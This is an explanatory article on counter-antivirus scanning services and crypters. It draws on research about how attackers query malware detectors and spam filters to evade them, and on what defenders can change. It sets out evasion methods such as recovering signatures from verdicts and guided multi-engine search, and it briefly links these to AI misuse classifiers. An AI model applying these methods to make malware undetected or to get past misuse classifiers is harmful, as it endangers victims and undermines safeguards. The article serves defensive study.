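# Counter-antivirus services, crypters and the testing of malware against detectors

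## How malware detectors work and why attackers test against them

Malware is software written to spy on, damage or take over other people's computers. Antivirus products try to stop it using an antivirus engine, which examines a file or running program and returns a verdict, often just "flagged" or "not flagged". Malware authors can buy these products like anyone else, and they have long tested their programs against the engines before using them on victims. Since about 2009, criminals have also sold this testing to one another through what the security industry calls counter-antivirus (CAV) services.

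How much an attacker learns from testing malware against an antivirus engine depends on how the engine classified the file and whether the vendor finds out about the test.

### Four ways to recognise malware

The oldest method is the signature, a stored pattern from malware that somebody has already caught. According to Rutgers' course notes *Defenses Against Malware*, analysts run the new specimen on an isolated machine, watch which files and network addresses it touches, pick out a sequence of bytes that seems unique to it, and add the sequence to a database of millions. If a password stealer always carries the same forty bytes, every copy of the antivirus product will flag any file that contains them. A file gets past this stage if it matches nothing in the database. A truly new program does so without any effort from its author, and an old one may need only a small change. Some signatures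 are cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a whole file, and according to Kaspersky's *Machine Learning for Malware Detection*, the hashes of two almost identical files differ as much as those of two unrelated ones.

Heuristic rules deal with files that match no known signature. The engine looks for traits that malware tends to have, gives each a score, and flags the file if the total passes a threshold. Lenny Zeltser's *How antivirus software works* explains that one trait may not be enough to flag a file, but several together can be. For example, many legitimate programs import functions for capturing keystrokes, hiding windows or opening network connections, but few import all three. The engine may also emulate the file by stepping through its instructions in a simulated computer to see what it would do. New malware has to stay under the threshold throughout these checks, though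 the emulation cannot last long because a user is waiting for the file to open.

Behavioural detection monitors a program while it runs and steps in when its actions together look malicious. Microsoft's documentation for Defender, the antivirus product that comes with Windows, gives the examples of unusual changes to existing files and new entries in the list of programs that start automatically. Ransomware still has to encrypt the victim's files, however thoroughly someone has scrambled its bytes. To get past this stage, a new file has to do its work without producing a recognisable series of actions. Adding harmless actions does not necessarily help. For example, Kaspersky designed one of its behavioural models so that the suspicion score never falls as the log of a program's actions grows.

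The fourth method moves the decision to the vendor's servers, usually called the cloud, where the vendor can compare a file with what it has seen on all its other customers' machines. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes a case that began at 12:46 a.m. on 3 February 2018, when a customer in North Carolina encountered a new version of Emotet, a banking trojan. A small model on the customer's computer classified the file as suspicious under emulation. Defender then sent the cloud service a summary of the emulated behaviour, the file's name and size, partial hashes and signs of packing. At least nine classifiers in the cloud classified the file as malicious, and the service sent Defender an instruction to block it. Less than a minute after the first encounter, Defender had also uploaded a copy of the file for slower analysis. Within half an hour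 the campaign had targeted more than a thousand other potential victims, and Defender protected all of them.

Cloud scans take account of a file's reputation as well as its content. According to Microsoft's *What is a cloud security scan?*, Defender holds back unfamiliar files from the internet for this kind of check. This is a problem for attackers because repackaging a file to get it past signatures always makes it unfamiliar, so it stands out in a cloud scan.

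Real products combine all four methods, and the boundaries between them blur, but the older methods still do most of the detection. *AntiViruses under the Microscope* (Botacin, Domingues and colleagues, 2022) examined the inner workings of the ten most popular Windows products and concluded that static checks, which do not require running the file, still provided most of their ability to detect malware.

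### What an attacker can test in private

Static checks are also the ones that an attacker can study at leisure. Signatures and heuristic rules reach the customer as part of the product, so whoever has a copy can scan a file on a disconnected computer, change it and scan it again, and the vendor never hears about it. Microsoft conceded this in its account of the Emotet case: attackers can take the local client and "test our models without our knowledge all day long". To test the cloud service they have to contact it, and then Microsoft can react. (Whether it does react to a particular tester is less certain. The service was already answering billions of queries a day in 2018.)

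If a summary of a file is not enough to determine whether it is malicious, Defender's cloud service can request a sample. By default, according to Microsoft's documentation, Defender uploads common types of program file without asking the user, on the grounds that they seldom contain personal data. An attacker who tests new malware on a connected copy of Defender may therefore send it to Microsoft before using it in an attack.

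Behavioural detection monitors programs on the computer itself, and some of it works without a network connection. But when Defender notices suspicious actions, it reports them to the cloud service along with the process tree, a record of which program started which, according to Microsoft's *Client behavioral blocking*. An attacker who disconnects the test computer keeps the test secret but gets an unreliable result, because most victims will be running the connected product, which is stronger.

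Testers have measured this difference in strength. For its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), the independent laboratory AV-Comparatives tested 20 consumer products against 10,000 malware samples. It scanned every sample offline and online, then ran any samples the scans had missed while connected to the internet. The false alarms in the last column come from a separate set of clean files.

| Product | Flagged by offline scan | Flagged by online scan | Blocked by the end, after running | False alarms |
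|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.98% | 19 |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 99.97% | 2 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.17% | 54 |
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 14 |

So the average product missed about 880 of the samples when it scanned them offline, 320 when it scanned them online, and 21 by the time they had run. The laboratory stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and tested at the beginning of March, so vendors had about a month to catch up. A freshly repackaged file would probably evade the products more often. On the other hand, the laboratory made the test harder by removing some of the older samples that every product had caught. The gap between the columns is still useful, because an attacker who tests offline sees the first column, while most victims have protection closer to the third.

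### Why engines cannot simply flag more

A vendor could catch more new malware by lowering the heuristic threshold, but the engine would then produce more false positives, which are harmless files flagged as malware. Antivirus products act on their verdicts automatically, and a wrong one may remove a driver that the operating system needs. Kaspersky says that even one false positive in a million clean files can have serious consequences, and its *False Positives* compares the worst incidents, at large corporate customers, to the damage from a cyberattack. Before releasing an update, the company checks it against more than 120 million clean files, of which an engine with an error rate of one in a million would wrongly flag at least 120.

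Independent testers also mark products down for false positives. F-Secure and TotalAV had the highest protection rate in the March 2026 test but missed the top award because each raised 19 false alarms. Kaspersky's protection rate was 0.01 percentage points lower, but it raised only two false alarms and received the award. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) explains that a high malware score is "effortless" for a vendor that does not mind flagging clean files, and that a single customer's report of a false positive can lead to a great deal of engineering and support work.

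This leaves files that look somewhat odd but that an engine still has to let through. Packed programs are the standard example. Packers compress or scramble a program, which is why malware authors like them, but ordinary software companies also use them to make files smaller or to keep competitors from studying the code. A vendor that flagged every packed program would flag a lot of legitimate software. This makes the attacker's job easier than it first seems, because the malware only has to look enough like legitimate software that the vendor can't block it without blocking legitimate programs too.

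### Repackage, test, release, start again

A crypter is software or a service that repackages malware so that its file no longer matches known patterns. It typically encrypts the malicious program and adds a small routine that decrypts it when the file runs.

A CAV service runs a customer's file through many engines for a fee. The customer is paying for the service's promise not to pass the file to antivirus companies. VirusTotal, the best-known lawful multi-engine scanner, keeps uploaded files and shares them with the security industry. *Operation Endgame*, from the German technology site heise, calls AVCheck, a CAV service that police shut down in 2025, the "dark counterpart" of such portals. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* recounts that Scan4You, an earlier service, advertised that it shared no data with any security company.

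Crypters and CAV services are each of limited use alone. A customer who has only a crypter can't tell whether the repackaging worked, and one who learns from a CAV service that malware is being detected needs some way to change it. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, said in *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* that the combination lets criminals make malware undetectable and break into computers. Some sellers combine the two. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus* describes crypting services that scan the customer's malware to see how many products flag it and then encrypt it until it passes.

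A typical cycle starts when an author has a working program that many engines already flag. The author uses a crypter to make a repackaged copy, and the CAV service reports that, say, three engines still flag it. The author repackages and tests again until no engine does, then releases the file, which sellers call fully undetected, or FUD. Connected products on victims' computers send summaries and samples back to their makers, and eventually one of those makers identifies the file and sends out a new signature. The author then goes back to the crypter, possibly without changing the malicious program inside.

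A FUD result therefore applies only to the engines tested and the time of the test. Half of the 20 products in the AV-Comparatives test rely on engines from Bitdefender, Avira or Avast, so clean results from ten products may reflect only three engines. Customers are paying for time before their malware is detected. The Netherlands Police, in *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, attributed the demand to the wish to catch victims unawares, and malware expert Andreas Marx told heise that AVCheck served to keep attacks undetected "for as long as possible".

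### A clean scan and a clean run

Scanning services have mostly tested whether any antivirus engine recognises a file on the disk. A clean result means that none did, but attackers need the antivirus product to let the program do its work when somebody opens the file and it runs.

Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) illustrates the difference with Vawtrak, a banking trojan whose harmful part sat inside three nested programs. Its developers could easily alter the outer layers whenever scanners learned to recognise them. But the trojan can't steal anything until those layers come off, and protection ultimately depends on whether the product stops the harmful part at that point. Often the file does not get that far, because a mail filter has already rejected the message based on who sent it. The 2026 figures are consistent with this. When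 samples that its online scan had missed were run, the average product stopped about fourteen in fifteen of them.

VirusTotal (2007) warned against reading too much into its results because it used command-line versions of the engines, which lacked the behavioural analysis of the desktop products. An engine could therefore miss a file on VirusTotal that its desktop version would catch. The reverse can also happen because, according to VirusTotal's documentation, vendors often set up their engines there with stronger heuristics than customers get, so a file that an engine flags on VirusTotal may pass on a customer's computer. Some malware also behaves harmlessly when it recognises an analyst's test machine, so a clean run there doesn't prove that a file is safe.

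Even so, scan-time testing is worth the attacker's money, because static checks still do most of the detecting and a file that fails them never runs. The results also remain valid until the vendor changes something, since the local engine gives the same file the same verdict every time between updates.

A detector that stays the same becomes less effective over time, even if no attacker tests against it specifically. Kaspersky found that the detection rate of a simple test model fell over the eleven months after its training, and attributes the decline to new malware and new clean software that no longer resembled the training data. Query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the verdicts, lets an attacker speed up this decline. The whole trade in CAV services depends on what happens to an unchanged detector when an attacker can query it repeatedly. The same question has since come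 up for the misuse classifiers that AI companies use to block dangerous requests to their models.

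## Testing on bought antivirus products and on public scanners

Before anyone sold testing as a service, virus writers in the 1990s had to test their viruses on their own copies of antivirus products. Each product needed its own licence, installation and updates, so testing a virus against more than a few was a lot of work.

Polymorphic viruses made the results harder to interpret. A polymorphic virus alters its own code whenever it copies itself, usually by encrypting its body with a new key and rewriting the short routine that decrypts it. All the copies do the same thing, but a signature taken from one may not match the next. Virus writers could get thousands of variants without writing each one, though a product that missed one copy might still detect others. The University of Hamburg's *AntiMalware Product Test* (1999) scored scanners on polymorphic viruses and on viruses built with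 ready-made kits. A crypter produces variants in much the same way as a polymorphic virus, but it stays with the criminals, whereas analysts who caught a polymorphic virus could also study the code that altered it.

According to Virus Bulletin, antivirus vendors in 2000 still exchanged their entire malware collections only once a month, and a typical collection took up 5 to 10 megabytes. By 2010, about 50,000 new malware files appeared every day, and vendors exchanged samples daily.

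### VirusTotal and its sharing rule

In June 2004 Hispasec, a small security company in Málaga, Spain, opened VirusTotal to the public. Anyone could submit a suspicious file over the web or by email and see the results from several antivirus engines. David Harley, who worked with the antivirus company ESET, and Julio Canto, one of VirusTotal's engineers, describe its growth in *Man, Myth, Malware and Multi-Scanning* (2011). The service started with 11 engines and about 5,000 files. It processed more than 3 million files in October 2009, and by July 2011 it had 43 engines. VirusTotal's *How it works* now gives the number as over 70.

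Scanning was free. According to *The VirusTotal Story*, a vendor licensed its engine to VirusTotal and in return received a copy of any file that its engine missed but other engines flagged. By 2011 the industry was receiving tens of thousands of possibly infected files a day this way. Two similar sites, Jotti and VirScan, also shared their samples. From 2009 VirusTotal sold a subscription that let security companies and researchers search its whole collection and download files.

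Some honest users disliked handing over their files. When a member of the Full Disclosure security mailing list posted a VirusTotal result in September 2004, Smith (2004) replied that he did not feel comfortable sending a program to a company he knew nothing about. With a single upload, malware authors could test a file against many antivirus products without buying licences, but they had more to lose than honest users, so the site was a poor place to test anything they planned to use.

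Suppose a malware author uploads a new trojan to VirusTotal and 5 of 43 engines flag it. The author learns that the program needs more work, but VirusTotal now has a reason to send the file to the 38 vendors whose engines missed it. Vendors that confirm the file is malicious add detection for it to their products, perhaps with a signature for some part of the program that the author will reuse in the next version. When the author uploads that version, some engines may flag code that they missed the first time. Each further upload gives the vendors another version to compare with the earlier ones.

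Uploading malware to VirusTotal is a risk for its author even if no engine detects it. The engines' verdicts don't conflict, so they don't draw attention to the file, but VirusTotal still has a copy. Under its *Historic Terms of Service*, the site's partners immediately received every sample for review, whatever the verdicts. The author would be giving the finished malware to the companies whose products it was meant to evade, possibly before it reached the first victim.

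### Services that promised silence

Private scanners avoided this drawback by keeping customers' files to themselves, and several were for sale by 2009. The journalist Brian Krebs described two of them in the first post on his blog, Krebs on Security (2009). One, av-check.com, charged $1 per file or $40 a month to scan files with 22 antivirus products. (It may not be the same business as the AVCheck that police shut down in 2025, since similar names were common in the trade.) It promised to delete each file after the scan and share it with no one. It also claimed to run every product at its highest heuristic setting, a stricter test than most victims' computers would provide. The other, virtest.com, said it had turned off every feature that the products might use to report back to their makers. It also checked exploit packs, which are ready-made kits that attack the browsers of people who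 visit a web page. Both services accepted only virtual currencies such as WebMoney.

By April 2010, Scan4You was charging 15 cents to scan a file with 30 antivirus products (Krebs on Security, 2010). Customers could have a file rescanned every 1 to 24 hours and receive an alert when another product started to detect it, so they would know when to replace it during an attack. Trend Micro thinks some counter-antivirus services may have started as internal tools of criminal groups such as Rove Digital. Although the services promised secrecy, Trend Micro could see the web addresses that Scan4You's users checked.

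Sellers of fake antivirus software were among the customers. Their programs showed victims false infection warnings and charged them for a licence to remove the supposed infections. For *The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software*, Stone-Gross, Abman and colleagues (2011) obtained copies of 21 servers belonging to three such businesses, which together had taken in more than $130 million. Some gangs paid commercial services to track how many of the popular antivirus products detected their software, and adjusted its disguise until the detection rate was low. They apparently did not require a rate of zero, since a gang with millions of installations could do without the customers of a few antivirus companies.

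The revenue helps explain why they paid. One of the three businesses installed its program 8.4 million times in about three months and sold 189,342 licences. At list prices averaging about $60, those sales come to roughly $11 million, or $1.35 per installation, before refunds. Stone-Gross and colleagues don't identify which gangs bought scans, but at this rate a $1 scan would have paid for itself if it led to one extra installation.

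Other groups made detection checks part of distributing their malware. Harley and Canto describe Gangsta Bucks, which paid partners to spread a trojan called TDL4. Partners could see how many antivirus products detected the current version, and once most products detected it, the group supplied a repackaged one. Its instructions to partners showed what Harley and Canto call "something like Virus Total for blackhats".

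VirusTotal now sells confidential scans to organisations that have files they can't share. According to VirusTotal's *Private Scanning*, the company does not pass these files to anyone outside the customer's organisation and normally deletes them within 24 hours. The reports leave out the antivirus verdicts, but they show what the file did in a sandbox (a controlled environment that records a program's behaviour) and whether it matched detection rules written by other users. This information could help a malware author somewhat, but it would not show whether any of the antivirus engines flags the file, which is what CAV customers pay to find out.

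### What attackers gave away by testing in public

Many malware authors went on using public services anyway. The researcher Brandon Dixon spent about five years watching accounts on VirusTotal through its paid subscription. He scored each account on its behaviour (Softpedia, 2014). Accounts scored higher if they uploaded many files within a short time, checked duplicates or reused a pattern of file names, as malware authors tend to do when working through versions of one program. An analyst could then combine the score with other details, such as the account's country, and look more closely at suspicious accounts.

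One group that Dixon followed began with a single account and later created more than 15, from which it uploaded over 100 samples between mid-August and November 2012. Dixon could watch the group improve its malicious file and try to hide its infrastructure before the attack. Engadget's *Hackers are using Google's antivirus tool to test their attacks* (2014) reported that he had found several such teams, two of them linked to state-sponsored operations. Some were also reworking old malware until the engines no longer detected it.

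An account's behaviour alone does not show who is using it. People testing NetTraveler, a spying program, acted much like one of its targets, and Dixon classified them as its authors only because of their files and file names. People who test attacks for legitimate reasons can also look like malware authors. In 2021 the security consultant Xavier Mertens examined a malicious script from VirusTotal that connected to an internet address, and found that the address redirected visitors to the website of the tester's company.

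In *Needles in a Haystack*, presented at USENIX Security in August 2015, Graziano, Canali and colleagues looked for malware development across an entire public service, whereas Dixon studied particular accounts. They used the records of Anubis, the sandbox that had helped Stone-Gross and colleagues find the fake-antivirus servers. They filtered the submitted files in stages, aiming to keep only those that an individual had submitted by hand before anyone had seen them in use.

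| What remained after each step | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Everything Anubis received, 2006 to 2013 | 32,294,094 |
| Submitted by regular users, not in bulk | 6,660,022 |
| Not already in an earlier bulk submission | 522,699 |
| Previously unknown to Symantec | 420,750 |
| Previously unknown to VirusTotal | 214,321 |
| Proper program files | 184,548 |
| Not packed | 121,856 |

In the last step, the researchers removed packed programs because they wanted to check their results by reading the code. Malware authors often pack their programs, so this probably removed some of the files the researchers were looking for.

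A new file might just be another variant of known malware, so Graziano and colleagues required at least two versions that showed somebody making changes. They compared files submitted within a week of each other and grouped those that scored above 70 out of 100 for similarity. A chain of similar versions could extend from one week to the next, so one group could cover a project lasting months. This produced 5,972 groups, averaging 4.5 files each.

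An expert then examined 157 of the groups by hand and judged that 66 showed malware development. The researchers used these labelled groups to train a classifier on features such as how many functions changed between versions, how soon the author uploaded each file after creating it, and whether the program tried to contact the uploader's network. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the labelled data and tests on the rest, the classifier found 97.4% of the development groups and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the others. These rates are rough because there were so few examples, and a different split of the same data gave 11.1% false positives.

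The classifier flagged 3,038 groups in the whole set, and the researchers found no mistakes in a random sample of 20. Antivirus engines later recognised malware in 1,474 of the groups, including 1,082 with trojans, 83 with backdoors and 45 with botnet software. Many of the remaining groups contained probes, small programs written only to collect information about the sandbox. The paper counts these as malware development too, so the number of groups that involved work on an actual attack program is probably closer to 1,500 than to 3,000.

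Some malware authors left clues to their identity in the files they uploaded to VirusTotal. One person uploaded four nearly identical versions of a trojan within a few hours, followed by another program with the fourth version hidden inside it. Graziano and colleagues collected VirusTotal's results months or years after the uploads. No engine had recognised the first four files, while 37 out of 50 had flagged the last. The trojan was built to contact a computer at the internet address from which its author had uploaded it, and the researchers found similar connections back to the submitter in 1,817 other groups of files.

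Symantec later found 228 of the files on its customers' computers, on average 135 days after their submission to Anubis. Some reached more than 1,000 machines in 13 countries. These counts are minimums because the data covered only some of Symantec's customers. For these files, someone checking the uploads as they arrived would have had more than four months' warning on average.

The researchers also searched the full Anubis records for malware from twelve famous spying and sabotage campaigns, and for each campaign found at least one file that had been uploaded before the campaign became public. The earliest file came one month before for Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and 44 months before for the spying program Regin. These uploads are weaker evidence of testing by attackers, because the malware was already in use and some of the files came from American universities,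 probably through automatic collection. But they show that a file shared with the security industry may go unexamined. Testing malware in public was therefore risky, but for years less so than the sharing rule suggests.

The publicity made that risk easier to see. Engadget expected Dixon's findings to push careless groups into hiding their activity, and Graziano and colleagues warned that malware authors might move to private checkers. IT Security Guru (2018), summarising a Bleeping Computer report, said that three quarters of malware samples from scanners that don't share files never reached sites like VirusTotal. Antivirus products may still catch such files when they run, but defenders lose the chance to study them while the malware authors are still changing them.

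## What an attacker learns from a detector's yes or no

When malware authors moved from public scanners to private ones, they still got verdicts, but antivirus companies no longer got the files. Each verdict is only a yes or a no, so it isn't obvious how much an attacker can do with many of them. Researchers began to work this out in 2004, some by studying virus scanners and others by studying spam filters, where a sender with a test account can keep altering a message and see which versions arrive.

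### Recovering a signature from verdicts alone

In *Testing Malware Detectors* (2004), Christodorescu and Jha tested three commercial scanners (Norton, McAfee and Sophos) on eight Visual Basic viruses. The scanners recognised the viruses in their original form. The researchers then made between 31 and 5,592 altered copies of each virus that still did the same thing, and counted how many each scanner missed. The miss rates varied widely, with McAfee missing 5% of the altered copies of Melissa and 75% of those of Anna Kournikova.

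In many cases, an outsider could recover the signature from the verdicts alone. The number of queries grew no faster than *k* log *n*, where *n* is the number of instructions in the virus and *k* is the number that belong to the signature. For a virus of 1,000 instructions and a signature of three, this means on the order of 30 queries. An earlier method from software debugging, whose running time grows with *n*², would take on the order of a million steps.

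The signatures themselves varied a lot. Norton recognised Anna Kournikova by a single line, while McAfee's signature covered the whole program. A whole-program signature hardly ever matches a clean file, but a small change to the virus can defeat it. Sophos used such signatures for three of the viruses and missed every altered copy of them. (While the paper was in preparation, the antivirus program on one author's computer quarantined the draft, because the table of recovered signatures looked like a virus.)

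The test used only eight script viruses, and the scanners of 2004 had no cloud service. The result still matters for any check that stays unchanged on the attacker's own computer, as static checks largely do.

### Spam filters and what the attacker knows beforehand

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, assumed that the spammer already knew every weight in the filter and didn't have to learn them. They also assumed that the filter's designer knew what the spammer stood to gain and how much each change to a message would reduce that gain. On a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, a standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 harmless words to each message.

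Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that allowed for the spammer's best response, and it missed only 93 spam messages. Its false positives fell from two to none, because spammers in this model seldom send unaltered spam, so a message that looks like unaltered spam is more likely to be innocent. The new filter helped less against a spammer who swapped words for synonyms, reducing missed messages from 408 to 164. Both results depended on the designer knowing the spammer's methods and budget, which a real designer would have to guess.

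In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, can submit any message, and sees only the verdict. The attacker wants to find one message that passes and differs as little as possible from the one they wanted to send, which is a more modest aim than mapping the whole filter.

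Lowd and Meek proved results for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature of the input and flag it if the total passes a threshold. If the features can vary smoothly, the attacker can get as close as they like to the passing version that differs least from the original, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Features that are either present or absent, such as words, are harder for the attacker. Even deciding whether a given word can affect the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But the attacker can find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes without knowing this.

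Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker could use, and the worst run took about 6.5 million. Over half the time, the result was within 17% of the minimum cost. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the method failed because the attacker never found a single word that changed the verdict. An attacker can scan 9,000 files on their own computer without drawing the attention that sending 9,000 emails to a test account would. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and expected that an attacker who knew the field would need far fewer queries.

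*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to detectors in which either the flagged or the unflagged inputs form a convex region, one without dents or holes. Reconstructing such a detector can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, but finding one good evading input often doesn't.

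The number of queries an attacker needs depends on how the size of a change is measured. Take a detector with 100 features whose flagged region is convex, and an attacker who will accept twice the minimum change needed to evade it and whose first high and low estimates of that minimum differ by a factor of 1,000. If size is the sum of the changes to all the features, the bounds in the paper imply that the attacker needs at most about 1,000 queries. If size is straight-line distance, any method needs at least 1.3 million queries in the worst case. So a defender can't assume that evasion always takes few queries or always takes many.

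### Why twenty answers can be enough

Suppose somebody picks a position between one and a million, and you may ask only yes-or-no questions. If you ask whether it lies in the first half, either answer rules out 500,000 positions. Halving the remainder again leaves 250,000, and after ten questions fewer than a thousand remain. Twenty questions are enough to find the position because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

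Narrowing a gap of size *G* to a precision of *η* takes log₂(*G*/*η*) questions, rounded up, and Nelson and colleagues note that no method can guarantee fewer. Searching a thousand times as many possibilities takes only ten more questions, so a defender gains little by making a threshold finer to hide it.

An attacker learns the most from a detector's answer when yes and no are about equally likely. If 99 of every 100 answers are "flagged", an average answer carries about 8% as much information as it would with an even split, so the attacker needs about 250 answers to learn what 20 evenly split answers would provide.

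For yes-or-no answers to guide a search, the possibilities also need some order. On a combination lock with a million settings, a near miss looks like any other miss, so a thief has to try about half a million on average. Lowd and Meek give a similar example of a filter that lets through exactly two messages. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying everything. But nobody could use such a filter. An antivirus engine has to let through almost all legitimate software, so a great many inputs pass, and some of them are close to what the attacker wants.

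### A worked example with 35 engines

A multi-engine scan returns many verdicts at once. Suppose that each of 35 engines flags a new malware variant with probability 0.2, independently of the others. An attacker who learns only whether a variant passed all 35 has to try variants at random until one passes. Each variant's chance of passing is 0.8³⁵, or about 0.0004, so this takes about 2,500 variants on average.

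Now suppose that the attacker sees each engine's verdict and can fix one without disturbing the rest. About seven engines flag the first variant. Each fix works with probability 0.8 and so takes 1.25 tries on average, which makes about nine further scans and ten in all. (An attacker who could work on all the failing engines at the same time would need only about three.)

| Engines | Chance that each flags a variant | Scans needed by blind search | Scans needed with separate verdicts |
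|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.2 | about 2,500 | about 10 |
| 35 | 0.5 | about 34 billion | about 36 |
| 15 | 0.2 | about 28 | about 5 |

Scan4You charged 15 cents per scan in 2010. At that price, the blind search in the top row would cost about $375 and the guided search $1.50. Against the better engines in the middle row, blind search would be infeasible, but guided search would still cost less than $6.

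The weakest assumption is that the engines are independent. Many products license the same engine, and separate vendors sometimes use the same clue to detect a piece of malware. Norton and Sophos, for example, both relied on the same line of the Anna Kournikova worm. If the 35 products behave like 15 independent engines, the bottom row applies. Both searches become easier, but blind search gains far more, so the example exaggerates the value of separate verdicts.

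However, a guided search needs more than ten scans if the changes interact, because a fix that evades one engine may trigger another. In the extreme case, every fix alters the file so much that none of the engines' earlier results still apply, and the guided search needs 2,500 scans again. A crypter that rewrites the whole file on each run may come fairly close to this. Real attackers probably fall somewhere between the two columns, but the arithmetic doesn't show where.

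Engines also differ in strictness. If some flag many more variants than others, both searches take longer than the table shows, even if the average stays at 0.2. An attacker would need 100 tries on average to get past a single engine that flags 99% of variants. The figures also leave out detection at run time, so they understate the effort a working attack takes.

### What a defender can alter

The example suggests several changes a defender could make, starting with the price of a query. Ten scans would cost as much as 2,500 do at 15 cents only if the price rose to $37.50 a scan, which few honest users would pay. A defender can also make queries riskier for an attacker, for instance by keeping the file, as VirusTotal does, or by closing accounts that trigger too many flags. If flags can close an account, each one hurts the attacker more than a clean verdict does, so *Evading Black-box Classifiers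 Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) measures how much an attacker learns per flagged query.

The two columns of the table differ because of how detailed the verdict is. If a service reported only "passed" or "failed" for all 35 engines together, the attacker would have to guess which changes helped, while even a count of flags would show whether a change had helped. Gaikwad (2026), in *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, tested the opposite extreme, where the user also receives the nearest input that would have got the other verdict. With that input, an attacker could reconstruct a classifier with up to 200 times fewer queries than a published method that used verdicts alone. Honest users also like explanations, particularly a software company whose program an engine has wrongly flagged.

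Delaying verdicts works mainly against guided searches, because each step depends on the last answer. If every verdict took a day, a search of ten scans would take ten days and one of 36 scans more than five weeks. Delay does little against blind search, since the attacker can submit 2,500 variants on the same morning. An engine on a customer's computer can't delay its verdicts like this.

A defender can also make the answers less reliable by withholding some verdicts. Gaikwad calculates that if a detector does this at random for a fraction *α* of queries, an attacker who ignores the blanks needs 1/(1 − *α*) times as many queries. Withholding 30% of verdicts raises the number of scans needed from ten to about 14, a small gain given that honest users would also lose about 30% of their verdicts.

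A detector can withhold its verdicts only on inputs close to the boundary between flagged and unflagged. This works well against an attacker who already knows the boundary, since they can never confirm that an input just on the unflagged side will pass. But an attacker who doesn't know the boundary learns from each withheld verdict that it is nearby. In Gaikwad's worst cases, that attacker needs vastly fewer queries than if verdicts were withheld at random. For some simple classifiers, the two rules require about the same number of queries, because the ordinary verdicts already let the attacker halve the remaining possibilities each time. Giving wrong answers is even harder to justify, since some of them would be false positives.

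A defender who can link queries to one person can notice that ten slightly different files belong to one project. Early defences of this kind assumed that an account or internet address would identify the person, and that attackers would hardly cooperate with each other, according to *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023). But attackers can open more accounts. Gaikwad cites a case from February 2026 in which the AI company Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three competitors who were copying its abilities. They had used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 exchanges per account. They wanted to train their own models, not evade a detector, but an attacker testing files could spread queries across accounts in the same way.

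Finally, the defender can change the detector, so that the attacker's earlier answers describe a version no longer in use. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of today's filter would be useful tomorrow, and Nelson and colleagues asked whether an attacker could still succeed against a detector that adapts while being queried. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that AI models can't change their decision boundaries in response to incoming queries. They tested defences that instead reject suspicious queries or give misleading answers to them, mostly against attackers of image classifiers. They found that a more robust model still needed such defences, but that an attacker who adapted to the defences could evade them unless they adapted too.

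A vendor whose engine runs inside a CAV service has lost most of these options, because the service's operator sets the price, decides how much detail to show and has no wish to link anyone's queries. The vendor can still update the engine often, or move part of the decision to its own servers, where it regains the other options.

### Finding a gap and closing it

Whether a gap in a detector is worth finding depends on how long it stays open. Suppose an attacker needs ten scans to produce an undetected variant, and each takes twelve minutes, including the work on the file between scans. The attacker then has a new variant in two hours. If vendors block it 24 hours after its release, and the attacker starts on the next one only then, the attacker has working malware for 24 of every 26 hours, or 92% of the time. The share falls to 50% if vendors respond in two hours, and to 8% if they respond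 in ten minutes.

If an attacker waits until the current variant is detected before searching for the next, the share of time they have working malware depends only on the ratio of search time to response time. A defender therefore gains as much by doubling the search time as by halving the response time. An attacker who prepares the next variant while the current one still works has no interruption as long as the search is shorter than the response. If the search takes two hours, cutting the response from 24 hours to three would achieve nothing against this attacker, while cutting it from three hours to one would leave them without working malware half the time.

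An attacker finds a gap in detection by making a series of queries, and can automate much of this work. To close the gap, a vendor has to come across the file, decide that it is malicious, write a detection that covers more than that one file, test it on clean software and send it to customers. Private testing delays the start of the vendor's work until the malware reaches its first victim, and this delay may help the attacker more than the verdicts do. A cloud service can reduce the time the vendor then needs to almost nothing for some files, as Microsoft's did with Emotet in 2018.

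A closed gap can also reopen. Dalvi and colleagues let their spammer and filter respond to each other for several rounds. The filter learned to discount the harmless words that the spammer was adding, so the spammer switched to others. After the next round of training, the filter again treated the old words as harmless, and the spammer went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels without settling. Antivirus vendors avoid some of this by keeping old signatures.

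### Secrecy that queries wear away

Much of a detector's strength against a new file comes from the attacker not knowing exactly what it looks for. Cryptographers have distrusted this kind of protection since 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the system. Only the key should need to be secret, and users should be able to change it easily. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* describes the principle as a demand that a system withstand unhindered probing, then questions whether obscurity is as useless as the principle implies.

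Someone who tries a wrong key on a good cipher learns only that the key is wrong. A detector's secret is instead its rules, and every verdict reveals a little about them. The algorithm in Christodorescu and Jha's study recovered signatures from a series of verdicts alone.

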